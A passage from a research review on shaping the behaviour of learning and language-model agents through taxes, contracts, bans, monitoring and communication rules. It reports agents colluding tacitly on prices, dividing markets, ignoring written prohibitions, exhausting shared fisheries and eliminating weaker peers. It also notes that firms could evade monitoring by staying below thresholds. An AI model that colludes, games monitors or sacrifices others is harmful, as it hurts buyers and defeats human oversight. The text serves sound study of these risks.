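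None of these experiments used Harvest or Cleanup, but we can work out what some restrictions might do there. In Harvest, a ban on taking the last apple in a patch would stop patches from dying, although requiring agents to leave more apples would be better because a nearly empty patch regrows slowly. In Cleanup, the designer could forbid picking whenever pollution exceeds some level well below 40%. Selfish agents already return to cleaning when there is nothing to pick, so the ban might bring them back sooner. Willis and colleagues' cooperative agents differed from the selfish ones by starting to clean at lower pollution levels. Each agent would still prefer the others to clean, however, and none of these studies tested the rule.

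Agents can also restrict one another. Pérolat and colleagues (2017) studied learning agents that kept others out of territory in a world like Harvest. An agent with a patch to itself suffers the whole loss from overpicking, so it has a reason to hold back. This fits Willis and colleagues' finding that one agent alone gathered more than seven did together, even when the seven shared their rewards. Willis and colleagues point out that if the agents pooled everything, all would be better off with one harvesting and six idle, but without pooling the six would get nothing.

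### Contracts, mediators and refusal

The designer imposed all the taxes and bans described so far. An alternative is to offer agents an arrangement they are free to refuse. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposed formal contracts for reinforcement-learning agents, which make payments conditional on what the agents jointly do.

The players in the earlier dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, could sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 3. A lone defector would then get 2 and its partner 3. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so both cooperate, each gets 3, and no payment is made. If either refuses to sign, the original game applies and each gets 1, so neither can lose by signing.

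The payment has to exceed 2, just as an imposed fine would. But the contract needs no regulator to choose the amount, as long as something enforces payment. Willis and colleagues object that such contracts become complicated in larger worlds, because they may need a payment for every combination of actions in every situation. Their own scheme needs agreement on only one number, but it always redistributes rewards, even when everyone behaves well.

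A mediator can achieve the same result without payments if agents may delegate their decisions to it. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players when both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 3. If only one delegates, the other faces a defector and gets at most 1. Delegating to this mediator is never worse for a player than deciding for itself. Delegation restricts the agent, which no longer has a choice, but the agent has accepted that restriction.

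The right to refuse a contract protects agents even if the designer misjudges their interests or doesn't know their utilities, because an agent that understands the offer will reject one that leaves it worse off. But this right also limits what the designer can achieve. With seven agents in Cleanup, six might sign a contract to share the cleaning while the seventh refuses and picks apples beside the river that the others keep clean. The offer therefore has to specify what happens if an agent refuses, for example that the contract is cancelled for everyone. The right to refuse protects only those who are offered the contract. Two firms would willingly sign a contract to restrict output, and their customers would pay higher prices.

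### Mediating the choice of agents

People who use AI agents face a dilemma before the agents meet, because the best agent to send depends on which agents other people send. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that mediators should intervene at this stage. Their mediators can ban certain models or tools, pay people to choose different ones, recommend choices or reveal information.

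In one example, two parties choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Both choose the cheap model and the second adds the tool, which gives each a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first party gets 4.62 and the second 3.85, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. A fee of just over 0.05 for using the tool would have the same effect. The second party loses 0.05 either way and would refuse the ban if it could, but both parties would gain if the first paid the second between 0.05 and 0.72 to accept it.

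A mediator that only makes recommendations can also help. Suppose two parties want their agents to use the same message format, but one prefers free text and the other a structured format. Each party gets 5 if both agents use its preferred format, 3 if both use the other format, and −2 if the formats differ. If the parties choose independently, they may randomise and get less than 1 each on average. If a mediator tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both, neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, and each gets 4 on average.

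Madmon and Tennenholtz then compare restriction and payment using results from bargaining games between language models. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models, and a table gives the average payoffs for every pairing. With no mediator, the total payoff at equilibrium is about 0.073. Restricting both people to models from one company raises it by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, and giving Alice and Bob vouchers if both comply, raises it by about 30%. The vouchers cost around 10% of the original total. Even if that whole cost were counted as a loss, the gain would be nearly twice the gain from the restriction.

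Madmon and Tennenholtz compared changing rewards with restricting actions in the same setting, as Oesterle did with tolls and closed roads. Baumann, Hua, Willis and their colleagues changed only rewards. Oesterle's Dining Diplomats and navigation experiments tested only restrictions, apart from the change in the diplomats' rewards. Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated the equilibria from the table and did not observe anyone learning to choose, which limits their comparison. They also optimised the vouchers but tried only one kind of restriction, so a better choice of permitted models might have narrowed the gap.

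The restriction was also fragile. Madmon and Tennenholtz had to exclude one outdated model from the permitted family, because allowing it created a second equilibrium in which both parties chose that model and the total was lower than with no restriction.

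## Competing firms: instructions, fines and suspensions

Most of the designers in the previous section wanted agents to cooperate, but a competition authority usually wants firms to compete, because firms that cooperate charge customers more. The authority can forbid collusion, fine firms for it or suspend them from the market. But when learning programs set the prices, it may find no agreement to forbid and may be unable to tell whether the firms are colluding.

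### Whose welfare a cap serves

Oesterle and Sharon cap output in a two-firm Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and total output determines the price. With a price of 120 minus total output and a unit cost of 12, a firm that produces *q* while its rival produces *r* earns *q*(108 − *q* − *r*). This profit is highest when *q* = 54 − *r*/2, which holds for both firms only if each produces 36.

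The cap of 27 per firm lowers total output to the monopoly level of 54, which is what a single owner of both firms would produce, and raises each firm's profit from 1,296 to 1,458. Oesterle and Sharon count this as an improvement because they measure social welfare by the players' utilities, and the buyers are not players. If we include consumer surplus, the cap reduces welfare from 5,184 to 4,374.

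A different restriction, requiring each firm to produce at least 54 units, would help buyers by lowering the price to the cost of production. Neither firm would produce more, because it would then sell at a loss.

| | No rule | At most 27 each | At least 54 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 48 | 66 | 12 |
| Combined profit | 2,592 | 2,916 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus | 2,592 | 1,458 | 5,832 |
| Profit plus consumer surplus | 5,184 | 4,374 | 5,832 |

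Objective shaping depends just as much on whose welfare the designer counts. A tax of 27 per unit would reduce output as much as the cap does. This is the Pigouvian tax for a designer who counts only the firms' welfare, because each extra unit lowers the price of the rival's 27 units by 1. A designer who also counts buyers' welfare would pay a subsidy of 54 per unit, which leads each firm to produce 54.

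Without a cap, the firms would find it hard to restrict output. If one produces 27, the other does best by producing 40.5, which earns it about 1,640. But firms that meet repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose that after any cheating both go back to producing 36. The cheat gains 182 once and loses 162 in every later round, so cheating is unprofitable if a firm values the next round's profit at more than about 53% of this round's. Firms can keep profits high this way without any agreement or message, which is called tacit collusion.

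### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs can discover this kind of scheme by trial and error. Two Q-learners, like the simulated drivers who kept tables of estimated values, repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. Their average profits ended up 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

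The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Two further tests support this explanation. Programs with no memory could not punish a cut, and their profits fell close to the competitive level. When the programs put little weight on future profits, punishment did less to deter cuts, and the gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Some collusion remained with three or four firms.

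Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they exchanged no messages, so banning communication between them would have changed nothing. Competition law has a similar gap. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), tacit coordination without communication is generally lawful, and the US court cases on algorithmic pricing up to then had all involved an agreement. In one, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

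Economists and computer scientists have since disputed how far these results apply to real markets, partly because the programs learned slowly. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than a year and a half if they changed prices every minute. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices started to rise much earlier, but leave the question of timing open. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same environment, though only in some runs.

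The collusion may also be specific to Q-learning. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Asker and colleagues that trace the high prices to this feature. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that collusion disappears if Q-learners experiment enough, and that in one study it broke down when programs were moved to an environment they had not been trained in. The paper also finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing software.

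Evidence from real markets shows that pricing software can raise prices, but not how it does so. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites estimates that German petrol stations' margins rose by 9 to 28% after they adopted algorithmic pricing, and that large online retailers using pricing algorithms raised prices by 10%. *Learning to Charge More* cites a finding that pricing software raised petrol stations' margins only where the stations had competitors. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show that the programs punished one another.

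### High prices without threats

Prices can also rise when no firm threatens another. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand from their own sales and then set the price that looks most profitable. If the firms' prices happen to rise together, each loses few customers, so a firm that ignores its rival's price concludes that buyers don't mind paying more and raises its price further. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also argues that high prices don't require threats. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* describes a related result in which one firm uses a no-regret learner, the other maximises its own revenue, and prices come close to the monopoly level.

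Many economists, including Calvano and colleagues, would not call this collusion, because they reserve the word for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding and punishing one another. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word for any prices above the competitive level, but warns readers not to confuse the two meanings. Buyers pay the same in either case, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because making punishment harder cannot lower prices if firms are not punishing one another.

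Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment directly. They copy a simulated market mid-run, force one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compare the rival's prices in the two versions. If both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one down to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original. Even without collusion, a firm that only maximises its current profit would follow between 29 and 44% of a cut.

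When one firm in the pricing game cheated by cutting its price, Q-learners cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and cheating lost money. This confirms Calvano and colleagues' finding. But only one of the nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted without training punished price cuts. Many of the others reached cartel-like prices through rules of thumb that did not depend on the market. Most of the models that wrote about starting a price war never started one.

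Trained agents could earn the same profits whether or not they punished price cuts. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small language model against two kinds of rival. Copies trained against a rival that matched their last price learned to keep prices high, but ignored price cuts when they later played each other. Copies trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts. Both groups could earn about 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel, so an authority could not tell them apart by profits alone. Only the copies that learned to match cuts could make undercutting unprofitable, and they did so in only four of nine training runs.

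### Protecting the firm that cuts its price

An online marketplace can discourage collusion without proving that it is happening. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two rules for deciding which sellers each buyer sees. The first shows only a fixed number of the cheapest sellers. If the sellers compete, they cut prices to cost so that buyers see them. Buyers have less choice but gain overall as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of the sellers.

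If the sellers collude successfully, this rule harms buyers. The sellers all charge the same price and the platform chooses at random which of them to show. The price is somewhat lower than without the rule, but not by enough to make up for the smaller choice.

Whether collusion survives the rule depends on how much sellers value future profits. Suppose the platform shows only one seller at a time. Each of the *n* colluding sellers gets 1/*n* of the monopoly profit on average. A seller that slightly undercuts the others gets nearly all of it once, and then nothing, because the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. If a seller values each round's profit at *δ* times the previous round's, colluding is at least as good as cheating when

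(1/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

*δ* has to be at least 0.5 with two sellers and at least 0.9 with ten. Programs that change their prices every few seconds could easily meet either threshold, because the next round's profit arrives almost immediately.

The second rule makes it harder for rivals to punish a seller that cuts its price. The seller keeps its extra visibility in later rounds as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Rivals therefore have to make much deeper cuts to take its customers. In theory, collusion then fails even if sellers are almost infinitely patient.

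In simulations with Q-learners, the first rule always lowered prices. It did not always help buyers, but it sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 35%. The second rule lowered prices much more and sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 75%. The doubts about whether real firms use Q-learning apply here too.

Both rules are restrictions for buyers, who cannot buy from a seller they aren't shown. For sellers, the rules are closer to external shaping, because a high price is still possible but less profitable. The second rule also treats sellers unequally, because a seller that cut its price earlier can keep its place ahead of a slightly cheaper rival. In the published version of the paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) acknowledge that the gains may require policies that are not neutral between sellers. This unequal treatment conflicts with Oesterle and Sharon's requirement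 that restrictions treat everyone alike, although any seller can earn the advantage by cutting its price first.

The platform also has to want lower prices. Johnson and colleagues find that rules that help buyers can also raise the platform's profits, depending on how it earns revenue.

### An institution for language-model firms

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training and instructions cannot guarantee how capable agents will behave once they interact. They want designers to change agents' incentives through monitoring, rewards and sanctions. In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a market with two firms and two products.

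A language model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise the firm's long-run profit. Each round, it saw recent quantities, prices and profits, then chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. It could keep notes for later rounds but could not message the other firm. The market comes from Lin and colleagues (2024), whose language-model firms tended to specialise in one product each. Dividing a market this way can be a form of collusion, because each firm gets a near-monopoly.

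Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, each firm's prompt prohibited it from coordinating output, dividing the market or holding back production to raise prices. The prompt also warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed.

In the third, a program checked the firms' quantities each round for sudden changes in the same direction, unusually similar output, high concentration and specialisation. A second program moved offenders through a published series of penalties. Offenders first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits, with a minimum of $200. The last penalty was a suspension, during which the firm could produce nothing for a fixed number of rounds. Firms could reduce their penalties by behaving well for several rounds. Each firm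 received regular notices about its own status and its rival's, with advice on how to return to good standing.

Since software applies the penalties automatically, this arrangement avoids the regress described by Grossi and colleagues, in which every enforcer needs another enforcer.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing two measures with their values in the competitive equilibrium. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output. A run counted as severe if, for example, specialisation was more than 150% above its equilibrium value.

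Three of the six pairings had the same model on both sides, and the other three paired different models. Each condition had 15 runs per pairing, or 90 in total.

| Average collusion score | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast for both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini for both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash for both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
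| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Monitoring and penalties lowered the average score in all six pairings. If they had no effect, all six scores would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. The written prohibition had little effect overall. It seemed to help when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

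### How large the penalty must be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a deterrence condition. Let *p* be the probability that the monitors detect collusion and penalise it, *S* the firm's expected loss from the penalty, and Δ*π* its extra profit per round from colluding instead of competing. Collusion doesn't pay if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*.

The same reasoning applied to the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, which had to be ten times as large when the designer caught only one violation in ten.

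We can estimate the numbers from the market that Lin and colleagues used. That market also fits the profits reported in the new experiment. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and each firm's cheaper product is the other's more expensive one. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each made only its cheaper product and restricted output to the monopoly level of 60, each would earn 1,800, so Δ*π* is about 356.

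A fine of 35% of 1,800 is 630, which would be enough if the firm had at least a 56% chance of paying it in any round. With a fine of 100%, a 20% chance would be enough. But these figures assume that the firm could be fined in every round. In the experiment, the first penalty took effect around round 5 on average, and the first step was only a warning. By then, firms colluding at the monopoly level would have gained about 1,400 each, so a single fine of 630 could not have removed the gain even if it were certain. The condition should therefore compare the expected penalties with the total gain before the firm stops colluding.

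A fine on profits also has to depend on the firm's behaviour. If a firm expects to lose 75% of its profit whatever it does, the most profitable quantities are the same as before. The fine changes its choice only if it understands that producing a more even mix will reduce later fines.

The threat of penalties alone did not deter every firm from breaking the rules. Across the 90 runs, firms received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 runs had at least one of these. The firms may have learned from being penalised, or the penalties may have deterred some violations but not others.

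### What the experiment compared

The third condition was mostly external shaping, with 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. The system refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firm had not broken the rules for long enough. The threat of suspension may have influenced firms that were never suspended, but actual suspensions can account for very little of the effect. Suspending a firm in a two-firm market also leaves buyers with a monopoly.

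The written prohibition was an attempt at internal shaping, so the experiment mainly compared the two kinds of objective shaping. It didn't test a rule that made dividing the market impossible, such as a minimum quantity of each product.

The prohibition was also a weak form of internal shaping. The firms' main instruction was still to maximise profit, and the prohibition itself included an instruction to choose quantities that "maximise YOUR firm's profit". The result is good evidence that a short rule in a prompt may fail when it conflicts with the agent's main goal. Training might still work, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues distinguish their prohibition from Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles.

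The second and third conditions also differed in more than the fine. Firms in the third received feedback on whether they were breaking the rules and advice to diversify their products. They may have followed this advice partly because it was more specific than the prohibition. A group that received the same notices but paid no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

### What the collusion score measures

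The monitors looked for concentration and specialisation, the same two measures used in the final score. Firms therefore paid fines for behaviour that counted in the score, and they received notices explaining how to avoid it. The lower scores show that the firms responded to the rules but not that buyers paid less, and the main results include neither prices nor consumer surplus.

This matters because firms can specialise without restricting output. In the competitive equilibrium of Lin and colleagues' market, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, and the price is about 63. The firms often settled at around 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm makes 80 units of the product it can make more cheaply, total output of each product is 85 and the price is 57.50, below the competitive price. Each firm also earns slightly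 less, about 1,438 instead of 1,444. The scoring method would still class this as severe collusion, because specialisation is more than 200% above the competitive level.

The reported profits suggest that something similar may have happened in the new experiment. With no rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, which is what competing firms would earn in just under 28 rounds. Lin and colleagues ran their market for 50 rounds. If the new runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms described as colluding earned no more than they would have by competing. If the runs lasted only 25 rounds, the firms gained from dividing the market, but less than half of what they could have gained from full collusion.

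Under monitoring and penalties, profits fell by 16%, excess concentration by 63% and excess specialisation by 80%. Fines probably account for part of the fall in profits, so the firms' earnings from buyers may have changed by less than 16%. Higher production costs may also have reduced profits, because a firm that diversifies has to make more of the product it makes less efficiently.

Tran and Yu's test would help show whether the firms were colluding in the economists' sense. If one firm suddenly made more of the other's main product and the other retaliated, the division would look like an enforced agreement. If the other firm did nothing, each might just have concentrated on what it made more cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not force such a change.

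The monitoring also required knowledge that a real authority might lack. The researchers based the thresholds on the competitive and monopoly outcomes, which they could calculate because they knew the firms' costs. They then adjusted the thresholds in trial runs and fixed the rules before collecting the final results, so they are less likely to have tuned the penalties to those results.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a market with two firms leaves out contracts, private information and firms entering or leaving. They also warn that firms could learn to keep colluding while staying just below fixed thresholds, and recommend tests with more firms, more models and open communication between firms. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. A replication that reported prices and output would show whether the penalties helped buyers or only made the firms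 produce a more even mix.

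## Language-model agents: cutting or rearranging communication

Competition law forbids rival firms to discuss prices, because talking helps them agree to sell less and charge more. People who share a fishery also need to agree to take less, but their agreement protects everyone who depends on the fish. A designer who restricts interaction by stopping agents from talking might therefore break up a cartel or ruin a fishery. When agents work as a team, the designer also has to consider that the messages that let one agent correct another can pass on errors.

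### People who share a resource

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compares communication, sanctions and both together in a laboratory game. In each round, participants divided tokens between a shared resource and an outside investment that always paid 5 cents per token. The more tokens the group put into the resource, the less each token there earned. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes this line of experiments and gives the yields.

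Suppose eight people share the resource and each token in it earns 23 − *X*/4 cents, where *X* is the group's total. The group then earns *X*(18 − *X*/4) cents more than if it had put those tokens in the outside investment. This gain peaks at 324 cents when *X* is 36. But if each participant considers only their own earnings, the Nash equilibrium is 8 tokens each, as Ostrom reports. *X* is then 64 and the group gains 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

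Groups that could not talk averaged 37% of the maximum when each member had 10 tokens per round, and −3% when each had 25. The latter groups would have done slightly better by not using the resource at all.

After ten rounds without communication, the experimenters let some groups sit together and talk before each later round. Choices stayed private, participants learned only the group's total, and nothing enforced their promises. Game theory predicts that talking will change nothing, because a participant still earns more by breaking a promise. In the example, if everyone keeps to an average of 4.5 tokens, each gains about 40 cents per round. A lone cheater gains about 76 cents by investing 10 tokens, and more than a dollar by investing 20.

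Most people kept their promises anyway. When participants had 10 tokens each, groups reached nearly 100% of the maximum, and participants invested more than agreed in only 19 of 368 decisions. With 25 tokens each, when cheating paid more, they broke 13% of their agreements but still reached 62% of the maximum. When someone cheated, the others complained angrily about the unknown culprit, which was often enough to restore the agreement.

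Other groups could not talk, but saw what each member had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. They often fined each other, although theory predicts that nobody will pay to punish for everyone else's benefit. A few fines seem to have been revenge on people who had invested little.

| Groups with 25 tokens each | Share of the maximum | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
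| No talk or fines | −3% | −3% |
| Talk before each round | 62% | 62% |
| Fines without talk | 39% | no net gain |
| One conversation, then fines | 85% | 69% |

Fines are external shaping, even when participants impose them on one another. Fines alone did little good, even though the groups that had only fines could see individual investments and the groups that talked could not. Without an agreement, a participant who is fined may not know how much they should have invested.

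In a further experiment, six groups of experienced participants could decide on a joint strategy and set their own fines. The four that did so averaged 93% of the maximum and broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The other two averaged 56% and defected 42% of the time. This comparison is weaker than the others because the groups chose whether to adopt rules, and those that managed to agree might have cooperated better anyway.

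Later experiments support communication more than fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* found that peer punishment did not raise the yield from a shared resource, whether or not people could also talk, and that communication was significantly more effective. Ostrom also co-authored a study in *Science* that a press report summarised as *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

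### A fishery run by language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a similar test for language models. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk freely. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

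The group can take 50 tons from a full lake every month without reducing the stock, so five agents who take 10 tons each earn 120 each over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they earn an average of 20. Even a purely selfish agent has good reason to hold back. If the other four take 10 each, it could take the remaining 60 at once, but would earn twice as much by taking 10 a month for the whole year. Taking everything earns it more only if it knows that fewer than six months remain, though it may have an incentive at any time to take slightly more than its share.

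Even so, most of the models did badly. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 tested, kept the resource alive for all 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Several smaller models never got past the first month. In four cases the average earnings were exactly 20 per agent, which means the agents took everything at the first harvest. Since the discussion comes after the harvest, these groups destroyed the resource before they could talk about it.

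Piatti and colleagues then varied both the interaction and the instructions. Agents that could talk overused the resource 21% less than agents that could not, and 62% of what they said was negotiation. In another variant, prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, a form of moral reasoning called *universalization*, significantly lengthened the time that the resource survived. The main results do not show which change helped more, because the effect of conversation was measured by overuse and the effect of the prompt by survival.

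It is also unclear whether the prompt made the agents care more about the group or only helped them with the arithmetic. Even an agent that cares only about its own catch benefits from learning that the lake will soon be empty. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which tests ways for agents to coordinate in the same game, leaves the hint out because it would give agents the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce.

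Silverio and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study* and found that the gain came mainly from the prompt's numerical instructions, not its moral principle. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. The universalization result is therefore weak evidence for internal shaping, although it shows that agents can manage a resource better when they understand it.

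### Newer models and reasoning

The replications also revised earlier findings about which models can cooperate. Silverio and colleagues found that a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource. Its developers had trained it to imitate a larger *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. They also found that older models benefited greatly from explicit limits in the prompt, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. Both replications used models from around the start of 2025, which newer systems have since surpassed.

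But better reasoning does not help in every social dilemma. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, with or without reasoning. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier test, SanctSim, in which agents could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those who did not. Reasoning models avoided the groups that allowed punishment and contributed less, which left them and the other agents worse off. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

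These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps an agent see what is in its own interest. In GovSim, an agent that thinks ahead sees that it would lose most of its future catch by emptying the lake. In a one-shot dilemma, careful thought only confirms that an agent gains more by defecting. On this reading, better reasoning should reduce overuse caused by poor planning, but not overuse that benefits the agent.

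Conversation may also matter less in GovSim as models improve. Agents that can work out the sustainable catch themselves need to talk only about how to divide it and what to do about cheats. People in Ostrom's experiments used their first discussions to settle such questions too, but they first had to agree on how their investments affected the total. To find out how much current models still need conversation, researchers would have to remove it again.

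### When one agent is greedy

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an agreement would hold after a newcomer joined. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before the arrival of a fifth, which was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%, and average earnings per agent fell from 66 to 35. In one of the more successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first but took less after the others explained their agreement.

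*Restitution Over Deterrence* found talk much less effective against a determined outsider. In a similar fishery, one greedy agent brought the stock to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure. When the researchers let the agents vote to return an offender's catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs each.

Returning the catch is a restriction, because it reverses the forbidden action. Unlike the fines in Ostrom's experiments, it also restores the resource, even if the greedy agent never learns to take less. But the rule works only if a majority votes for restraint. If three of five agents were greedy, they could leave one another's catches alone and confiscate everyone else's.

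### Teams with a common task

Language models also work in teams that share a goal, such as answering a question or writing a program. No agent gains by cheating, so the designer is mainly concerned with how the pattern of communication affects accuracy.

Suppose a job has three parts, and agents make a mistake in each part 10% of the time. If three agents each do one part and nobody checks their work, the finished job contains an error 27% of the time. If a coordinator catches and corrects three-quarters of the mistakes, this falls to about 7%.

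For a single question with a right answer, the agents can instead answer separately and vote. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and those who err give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. But if they talk first and two of them copy the first speaker, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, describe the general trade-off. Dense connections speed up both coordination and the spread of errors. Sparse connections contain errors but make it harder for the group to correct them. Bisconti and colleagues suggest measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents, and what proportion of agents adopt a risky behaviour. Their argument is conceptual, but experiments on team structure lend it some support.

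*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2024) tested how introducing faulty agents affects teams with different structures. Some teams passed work along a chain, some discussed it as equals, and others had one agent directing the rest. The teams with a director lost the least accuracy.

Kim and colleagues (December 2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team on four sets of tasks. Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator. Working independently keeps agents from spreading mistakes to one another but also from catching them, and in these tests the lack of checking did more harm.

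The best structure also depended on the task. Central coordination improved performance by about 81% on financial analysis, which agents can divide into parts and do in parallel. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. A designer worried about errors in such a task might therefore do better to use one agent than to rearrange messages between several.

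A central coordinator also makes the whole team depend on one agent. Bisconti and colleagues warn that a supervisor built on the same kind of model as the workers may share their biases, and that several supervisors may fail in the same way. In the example above, a coordinator that shared the workers' biases would catch far fewer than three-quarters of the mistakes. Using a different model for the coordinator, or giving the coordinator independent information, should reduce this risk.

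### Do the rules matter more than the models?

Several researchers argue that safety work has concentrated too much on individual models. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) argues that well-behaved agents do not automatically form a cooperative group, particularly when they share limited resources. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers choose who can address whom, what each agent sees and remembers, and whether agents act in turn or all at once. It proposes varying these features one at a time to find which cause harm.

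*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) applies this method to a different rule, which determines who bears the loss when a group fails. Three copies of a model hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds, without communicating, to contribute enough to reach a threshold. If they fall short, the rule determines which of them the game eliminates. Elimination represents throttling or shutting down an agent in a real system. Chen tested five rules on seven models, with 228 combinations of resources and thresholds.

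| Who is eliminated after a failed round | Lowest and highest share of agents eliminated, by model | Average of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round, then everyone | 0–41% | 9% |
| One agent at random | 9–40% | 19% |
| One agent chosen by vote | 8–76% | 33% |
| The agent with the least | 15–71% | 36% |
| The agent with the most | 9–58% | 32% |

A rule that eliminates the poorest agent gives the others a reason to sacrifice it. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and together need to contribute 10. The richer two could reach the threshold by themselves. But if everyone contributes nothing in the first round, the rule removes the poorest agent, and the other two can still contribute enough later. This rule eliminated an agent with the fewest units in 30 to 87% of games, depending on the model.

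Changing the rule shifted the share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Chen takes this as evidence that rules affect safety independently of the model, and the experiment supports that claim well, since only the rule changed. But the choice of model matters about as much. Under the same rule, the best and worst models differed by 31 to 68 points.

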